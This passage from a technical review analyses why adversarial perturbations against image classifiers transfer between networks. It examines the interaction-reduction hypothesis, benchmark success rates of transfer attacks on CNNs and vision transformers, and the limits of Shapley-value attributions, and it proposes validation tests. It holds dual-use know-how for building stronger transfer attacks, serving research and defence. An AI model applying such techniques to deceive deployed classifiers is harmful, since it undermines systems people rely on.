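$$L(x+\delta) - \lambda\,v(N) + \lambda\,\bigl[v(N \setminus B) + v(B)\bigr],$$

apart from a constant. For ResNet sources, λ was 1. If v is the loss increase, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the first two terms cancel, again apart from a constant. The attack then maximizes v(N ∖ B) + v(B), which is the damage done with an eighth of the regions missing plus the damage done by that eighth alone. If v is the margin, as in the 2020 paper, the cancellation is only approximate, and it is closest once a wrong class clearly leads, because the loss and the margin then rise at nearly the same rate. For the other sources, λ was 2, and damage done by the complete perturbation actually counts against the attack.

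Neither paper draws this consequence from its formula, but the consequence offers a simpler explanation of the results. The penalized attack searches for perturbations that still work when parts are missing. Another network probably responds to only some of the parts, so these perturbations are more likely to fool it.

This also explains why Wang and colleagues' perturbations still transferred moderately well when they used the penalty alone, without any classification loss. The penalty alone already rewards partial perturbations that raise the margin, so one would expect it to produce an attack. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that reducing interactions damages the patterns the network uses for inference.

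The two explanations are hard to separate because, for a given v(N), a smaller interaction between B and the rest means that the parts do more damage on their own. A test could compare two perturbations whose parts do equal damage on their own but whose v(N) differs. The one with the larger v(N) has more interaction, so it should transfer less well if interactions are the cause. It should transfer at least as well if the cause is robustness to missing parts. Neither paper includes this test.

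### Twelve techniques, one mechanism?

Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve ways of improving transfer all reduce interactions. They state propositions for eight of them, use analogies for three, and base their argument for the remaining one on the order of the interactions, meaning the number of other units present.

| Technique | What it changes | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Each step follows accumulated gradients | Proposition for a simplified form of momentum |
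| Linear backpropagation | Gradients skip the activation functions | Proposition for two classes |
| Adversarially trained source | The source learned from attacked images | Proposition |
| Patch-wise attack | Changes above the limit move to neighbouring pixels | Proposition for two classes |
| Intrinsic adversarial attack | The source is fine-tuned for more unusual perturbations | Proposition for one step |
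| Reverse adversarial perturbation | The search looks for flat regions of the loss | Proposition |
| Intermediate-level attack | A second stage enlarges the change in one layer's features | Proposition |
| Variance-reduced attack | Gradients are averages over noisy images | Proposition for one step |
| Skip gradient method | Shortcut connections count for more | Analogy with dropout |
| GhostNet | Random parts of the source are weakened | Analogy with dropout and with added noise |
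| Feature distribution attack | Small networks replace the upper layers | Analogy: a shallower network should curve less |
| Feature importance attack | Gradients come from many masked images | Masking destroys mostly high-order interactions |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network, and members of the group had earlier proved that it weakens interactions. SGM reduces the gradient from certain modules, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a kind of dropout on the gradient. For the feature distribution attack, they conclude only that smaller interactions are "very likely".

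The propositions also differ in strength. The one for momentum replaces the actual method with a plain average of all gradients so far, and Wang and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that a proof for all forms of momentum remains a challenge. It also gives both attacks the same total step β, which doesn't make their perturbations the same length. If the loss curves upwards, the averaged gradients lag behind the current ones and the perturbation ends up shorter, which is enough by itself to reduce its interactions.

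The proposition for linear backpropagation compares perturbations of equal length, but its conclusion is not specific to linear backpropagation. With two classes and no switching ReLU units, the Hessian is a positive multiple of wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of the logit. The loss gradient points along w or directly against it throughout the attack, so an ordinary attack moves along this line. That direction gives the largest possible δᵀHδ for a given length, and perturbations in any other direction, including random noise, give a smaller value. The conclusion would therefore hold for any procedure that turns the gradient away from this line, whether it improves transfer or ruins it. One-step and multi-step attacks also point in the same direction in this setting, so the proposition cannot explain a difference between them.

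Zhang and colleagues also used the theory to find and remove components of existing methods that could increase interactions, and they report that transfer usually improved further. This result is better evidence that the idea is useful than the propositions are, though removing these components may also change other properties of the perturbation.

### Loss in the proofs, margin in the measurements

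The 2022 proofs concern the cross-entropy loss of a network whose ReLU units do not switch between the clean and the attacked image. In such a network the logits are linear, and all interactions come from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits. The measurements in the 2020 paper and the maps of interactions in the 2022 paper use the margin, which lacks this curvature. Under the conditions of the proofs, the margin can produce interactions only if the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit, changes between coalitions.

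Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, wrong class A has 2 and wrong class B has 0, and each of two units adds 3 to B. Either unit alone raises the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the true one) from −2 to −1, because the first 2 points only bring B level with A. Together they raise it to 2, a gain of 4, so their interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

The theorem about balanced predictions does not carry over to this score. The theorem gives the largest interactions when a single wrong class dominates, but in that case the runner-up never changes, and the interactions in the margin game are all zero.

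The positive mean interactions that Wang and colleagues measured, such as 0.926 for PGD on ResNet-152, must therefore come from changes in the runner-up class or from ReLU units that switch. The proofs assume that neither happens, so they do not explain the correlation with transfer, though it may be real. Repeating the measurements with the difference between two fixed logits would remove the effect of runner-up changes and show how much interaction comes from the network itself.

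### Flat regions and the 2026 benchmark

A popular alternative explanation is that perturbations transfer well if they end in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image have little effect on the loss. Switching to another network is somewhat like shifting the loss surface slightly, so a perturbation on a narrow peak may no longer be on it.

For a quadratic loss, flatness and interaction are closely related:

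$$\delta^T H \delta = \delta^T\bigl[\nabla L(x+\delta) - \nabla L(x)\bigr]$$

The sum of the interactions, including the units' own curvature, is therefore the change in slope along the attack. If the attack ends on a flat peak, the slope there is zero, so the sum equals −δᵀg, which is negative whenever the attack initially raises the loss. So an attack that finds a flat peak will also have low interactions. Low interactions do not imply a flat peak, because the loss can level off along δ and still fall steeply in other directions.

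Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for flat regions with a high loss, but the proof of the proposition about RAP excludes such regions. The proof treats the ReLU units as fixed, which makes the cross-entropy loss convex in the input. A convex function has no flat peaks, because any point where its slope is zero is a minimum.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows an independent check of the penalty. It also includes transformers, which neither of the group's two papers tested. These models divide an image into patches and relate the patches through attention. Success rates for attacks made on a ResNet-50 are given in the table, in which ViT and Swin are transformers. By default, the benchmark adds momentum to attacks with modified objectives, such as the interaction penalty.

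| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Interaction penalty | 59.4% | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

In the benchmark, the penalty adds 1.5 percentage points to momentum on VGG-16 and almost nothing on the transformers. In the 2020 paper, PGD with the penalty beat momentum by 2 to 14 points when the source was ResNet-152. These large gains do not carry over to the benchmark's standard setting, which uses 10 steps instead of 100 and may be too few for the penalty to work.

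RAP, PGN and MEF all search for flat regions, and all three do far better than the penalty. PGN penalizes the size of the gradient, and MEF considers the worst points in a neighbourhood of the image. But searching for flat regions does not guarantee good transfer. GNP, which also penalizes the gradient's size, reached only 16.9% on ViT. The strongest attack in the table, OPS, instead combines random changes to the image with many transformations of it.

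These results are evidence against the penalty as a practical method, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because the benchmark did not measure interactions. MEF and OPS may well produce perturbations with very low interactions. If they don't, the claim of a common mechanism is doubtful. With 256 regions and 1,000 model runs a second, measuring the interactions for all 1,000 images of the benchmark would take less than nine minutes per attack.

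## How far the attributions can be trusted

Most criticism of Shapley values in machine learning is about explaining ordinary predictions, where the players are input features such as a person's income or a patch of a photograph. Some of these objections are weaker for perturbations, because removing the change to a pixel restores its clean value. Others apply in full, and a few tests on finished attacks would show how much they matter.

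### The game comes before the axioms

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attribution rule can satisfy every axiom and still not give the explanation people need. People usually explain an event by contrasting it with an alternative that could have happened. Shapley explanations typically contrast a prediction with the model's average output, which may not be the output for any real input. The clean image is a much better contrast for a perturbation, but the analyst still has to choose which score to attribute and how to divide the perturbation into units.

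That choice leaves room for abuse. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study a different use of the Shapley value, in which the players are training examples and the score is the performance of a model trained on them. They find that switching between equally defensible scores can change the credit substantially, and that someone can search for a favourable score with little effort. With perturbations, a researcher who wants the damage attributed to the main object could try several scores and grids and publish the most favourable map.

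Diehl and Wilson suggest measuring the largest difference in outcome across all defensible scores. This takes a lot of computation for training data, but much of it needs no extra model runs for perturbations. Each run outputs all the logits, so one set of runs gives the shares for the loss, the margin and the difference between two fixed logits. Only a new grid or new coordinates require more runs. If a region ranks first under all three scores, that finding doesn't depend on which of the three is used.

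### Equal shares, different attacks

Two attacks can have the same Shapley values and still need different defences. In an invented example, three units together raise the loss by 6 in both attacks, with shares of 3, 2 and 1.

| Units applied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase, attack A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Loss increase, attack B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

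Restoring unit 1 to its clean value halves the damage in attack A but changes nothing in attack B, where units 2 and 3 do all the damage without it. A defender facing attack B should restore unit 2 first. The two games differ only in the scores of two complementary coalitions, unit 1 alone and units 2 and 3 together, which are both 3 higher in attack B. A game in which complements have equal scores has Shapley values of zero, so adding this difference doesn't change the shares.

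Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, prove a general version of this. They judge an order of players by adding the players one at a time and summing the coalition's scores after each addition. With three or more players, the possible orders fall into at least two classes. For any game and any of these classes, one can change the scores so that all the best orders lie in that class while every Shapley value stays the same. The result also applies to removing units, because the damage lost by removing a coalition S, v(N) − v(N ∖ S), defines a game with the same Shapley values.

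Li and colleagues blame the linearity axiom. They give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible order, but it becomes the worst possible order when the games are added together.

Even without linearity, any rule that reduces the 2²⁵⁶ scores of a game with 256 regions to 256 shares gives some different games the same shares. By Young's theorem, any rule other than the Shapley value that divides the whole total and treats interchangeable units equally must also let a unit's share depend on more than its own marginal contributions. Reporting additional numbers, such as interaction indices, is more useful than changing the rule. In attack B, the interaction index is −3 for units 1 and 2, −3 for units 1 and 3, and 3 for units 2 and 3. In attack A, all three are zero.

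Someone who wants a good order can also search for one directly. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, divided into 196 patches, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, started with an empty image and repeatedly added whichever patch raised a vision transformer's confidence most. With only 4% of the patches visible, the transformer classified 90% of the images correctly, compared with 25% when the patches with the highest Shapley values were added first. The search should do better, since it optimizes nearly the same thing as the test measures. Estimation error may also explain part of the gap, because the Shapley values came from only 200 samples. Even so, the gap is large enough to caution against using a Shapley ranking to decide which parts to remove.

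The alternatives that Li and colleagues proposed, which fit an additive function to the scores without assuming linearity, brought smaller gains. The best of six such rules beat the best of eleven linear ones on 10 of 12 tabular datasets, often narrowly, and no single rule was best on every dataset.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a harsher result. It covers all methods, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the total and which treat the parts of an additive model separately. For model classes as rich as neural networks, these shares can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a small change in one feature.

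Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

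The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes that the user asks about. In the perturbation game the baseline is the clean image, so the theorem covers questions about smaller changes around the attacked image, but not about returning a pixel all the way to its clean value.

Suppose one pixel changes by t, measured in multiples of ε, and no other pixel changes. The loss rises by t on one network and by 3t − 2t² on another. At t = 1 the loss rises by 1 on both networks, so the pixel's share is 1 in each case. But a slightly smaller change would weaken the attack on the first network and strengthen it on the second. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example in which a feature has a positive share although increasing the feature further would lower the output.

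Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In their worst-case example, checking whether a model responds to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. Questions about a finished attack often take far fewer. For example, one can learn what the attack would do without a certain region by restoring that region's original pixels and running the classifier once, without computing a Shapley value.

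### Units that don't matter for the flip

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical definition of importance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they give functions for which irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones have zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

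The same thing happens with perturbations. Suppose that in the three-pixel example pixel 2 adds 1.2 to the loss on its own instead of 1, and that the prediction flips once the loss has risen by 3.5. The prediction then flips only when pixels 1 and 3 are both perturbed, with or without pixel 2. Pixel 2 is therefore irrelevant to the flip, yet the shares of pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 0.7 and 0.5, which ranks pixel 2 above pixel 3.

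The shares arguably measure something else, since pixel 2 does raise the loss. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that such numbers still mislead the people who act on them, and quotes earlier work promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. This is a fair complaint about how researchers have advertised Shapley values, but it doesn't show that the loss game divides the loss wrongly.

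The dispute has a practical solution. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper from the same critics, keeps Shapley values but uses logic to compute them, to avoid the reported failures. For perturbations, a simple option is to score a coalition 1 if it flips the prediction and the prediction stays flipped whichever other units join, and 0 otherwise. This score never falls when a unit is added, so a unit's share is positive if it belongs to a minimal set that guarantees the flip, and zero if it doesn't. In the example, the shares become ½, 0 and ½. However, checking every possible addition is feasible only with few units.

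The critics also disagree about what a good explanation should contain. Kumar and colleagues discuss beetles that grow long wings if the temperature is right and either of two mutations is present. They cite the view that people prefer the necessary cause, here the temperature. By Huang and Marques-Silva's definition, all three factors are relevant. An attack can have the same structure, with one unit that it always needs and two that can replace each other. If the score is 1 when the prediction flips and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the necessary unit gets the most credit and the other two still get some.

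### Regions and the pixels inside them

Another problem is that the attributions can depend on how pixels are grouped into regions. Suppose the loss rises by 12 if pixels a, b and c all change, and not at all otherwise. Each pixel's share is 4. If a and b form one region and c another, each region gets 6, although a and b had a total of 8 as separate pixels. A region's share can also depend on how the rest of the image is divided. If a is a region by itself, it gets 6 when b and c form a single region, but 4 when they are separate regions.

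*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows how people could exploit this when the players are owners of training data. Under common conditions, an owner can get paid more by dividing the data among several shell companies. Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's value stay the same however the other players are grouped. The only rule that satisfies both this requirement and group versions of the usual axioms is to add up the members' individual Shapley values. For images, this means computing pixel shares first, which region-based studies were trying to avoid. Lee and colleagues' faster estimator computes the group's total directly, but it would still need on the order of 150,000 model runs or more for a 224 × 224 colour image. It also assumes that exchanging individual players matters less as coalitions grow, which is plausible for training examples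 but which nobody has established for perturbations.

Zheng and colleagues' rule counts only joint effects that involve every member of a group, and it assigns 8 to the pair of pixels a and b. If pixel a also raises the loss by 2 on its own, the pair's value stays at 8 while the two pixels' individual shares add up to 10, so the rule is unsuitable for dividing the loss increase among regions. Zheng and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, avoids this mismatch for pairs but not for larger groups.

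A list of groups can sometimes describe an attack better than a list of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, for feature attribution in general, scores for single features fail even on very simple functions and scores for groups can succeed. In the example, a single score of 12 for a, b and c together describes the game completely, while shares of 4, 4 and 4 wrongly suggest that one pixel alone does some damage.

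The mismatch may be small in practice, because it disappears if the loss is quadratic.

### Partial attacks that nobody would submit

With 256 regions, half of the weight in each Shapley value comes from adding the region to sets of fewer than 128 others. An attacker with a finished perturbation would have no reason to submit only a fragment of it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead because they include sets of features that shouldn't count. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over every possible contrast gives a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others.

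This objection is strongest when partial inputs are unnatural. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic data but not on the unrealistic inputs KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The objection is weaker for partial perturbations, because they are themselves permitted attacks.

Small coalitions also cause less trouble here than in data valuation. Diehl and Wilson describe an ordinary regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution when a coalition contains only 80 records. The analyst then has to invent a score, and one software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records. A trained classifier produces logits for every partial perturbation, so every coalition has a score.

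How much weight to give small coalitions is still a choice. A good solution is to report a unit's average contribution separately for each coalition size. In the original three-pixel example, pixels 2 and 3 both have a share of 0.5. Pixel 2 contributes 1, 0.5 and 0 on average when zero, one or two other pixels are already present, while pixel 3 contributes 0, 0.5 and 1. A defender facing the complete attack cares most about the last number in each list. Permutation sampling produces these averages without extra sampling, since it already records what each unit adds at each position.

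### Experiments that remove parts of a perturbation

The most direct check on an attribution is to remove parts of the perturbation and see how the classifier's output changes. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, using 5,000 attacked ImageNet images, four targeted attacks and two networks. They divided each perturbation into regions of 13 × 13 pixels, removed one region at a time, and measured how far the true class's logit rose and the target class's logit fell. They called the sum of the rise and the fall the region's sensitivity.

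Xu and colleagues' measure is how much the score falls when a single unit is removed from the full perturbation, where the score is the target logit minus the true logit. However, they replaced negative effects with a small positive number, so their measure cannot be used to find regions that weaken the attack.

Sensitivity correlated with the size of the perturbation in each region. The correlation was weaker for the iterative fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount, than for the other three attacks, which concentrate their changes. The correlation supports using size as a rough guide to sensitivity for concentrated attacks. It doesn't test the Shapley value, which averages over coalitions of every size, because removing one region from the full perturbation covers only the largest coalitions.

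They also reran the attacks on selected pixels. When they excluded the least sensitive regions, which together accounted for 30% of the total sensitivity, they found attacks that changed far fewer pixels without increasing the norm. Restricting an attack to the area most important for the true class worked badly. In one example, where the attack made a network classify a flatworm as a knot, the largest regional distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The original perturbation had also promoted "knot" in other parts of the image, which the restricted attack couldn't use.

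In 2021, Wang and colleagues removed single components to see which logit they affected, but in their main experiments they didn't remove regions in order of their shares. Belahcen and Mussard ran the closest published test to this, on one pair of handwritten digits.

### Tests that are still missing

A proper test would rank the units by Shapley value, restore the top 10%, 20% and so on to their clean values, and measure the remaining loss increase. It would also apply only the top-ranked units to the clean image and measure the loss increase. Both steps are necessary because their results can differ. In attack B above, applying unit 1 alone causes the full loss increase, but removing it from the full attack has no effect.

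The results mean little without other rankings for comparison. These should include at least a random order. Gradient times perturbation, computed at the clean and at the attacked image, is a stronger baseline because it takes only two backward passes. For L2 attacks, regions with high shares often contain larger changes, so removing them also removes more of the perturbation's norm. A fair comparison would remove random regions with the same total squared change. Recording how often the prediction returns to the true class would also help, because the loss curve alone tests the shares against the same score that produced them.

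Repeating the attack is just as important. Mądry and colleagues found very different perturbations for the same image, but these could still raise the loss through the same regions. Comparing their share maps would show whether they do. If the maps disagree, each one describes a single perturbation rather than a weak spot in the classifier. The same comparison across networks trained from different random seeds, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, would show whether a weak spot comes from the image or from one particular network.

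The last control is to compare the perturbation with random noise of equal norm. If random changes of ±ε produce a similar map of absolute shares, the map shows where the classifier is sensitive to any change rather than what the attacker exploited. In their 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, but only for mean interactions.

Reversing the sign of every change gives another control with exactly the same norm, and for a quadratic loss it also separates two parts of each share:

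$$\frac{\phi_i(\delta) - \phi_i(-\delta)}{2} = \delta_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\phi_i(\delta) + \phi_i(-\delta)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\,\delta_i (H\delta)_i$$

The difference between a pixel's shares in the original and reversed attacks isolates the part that comes from the gradient at the clean image, and their sum isolates the part that comes from curvature. In the three-pixel example, the shares are 3, 0.5 and 0.5 for the original attack and −1, −1.5 and 0.5 for the reversed one. Pixel 3 has the same share in both because all of it comes from curvature. The method needs some care with very dark or bright pixels, because reversing the change may take them outside the permitted range.

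Published tests of the shares in this game using ranked removal, restarts, retrained networks or noise are hard to find. Computing time is not a good reason to omit them. With 256 regions, 100 sampled orders per attack and a classifier that handles 1,000 images a second, computing the shares for ten restarts on each of ten networks takes about 43 minutes per image.
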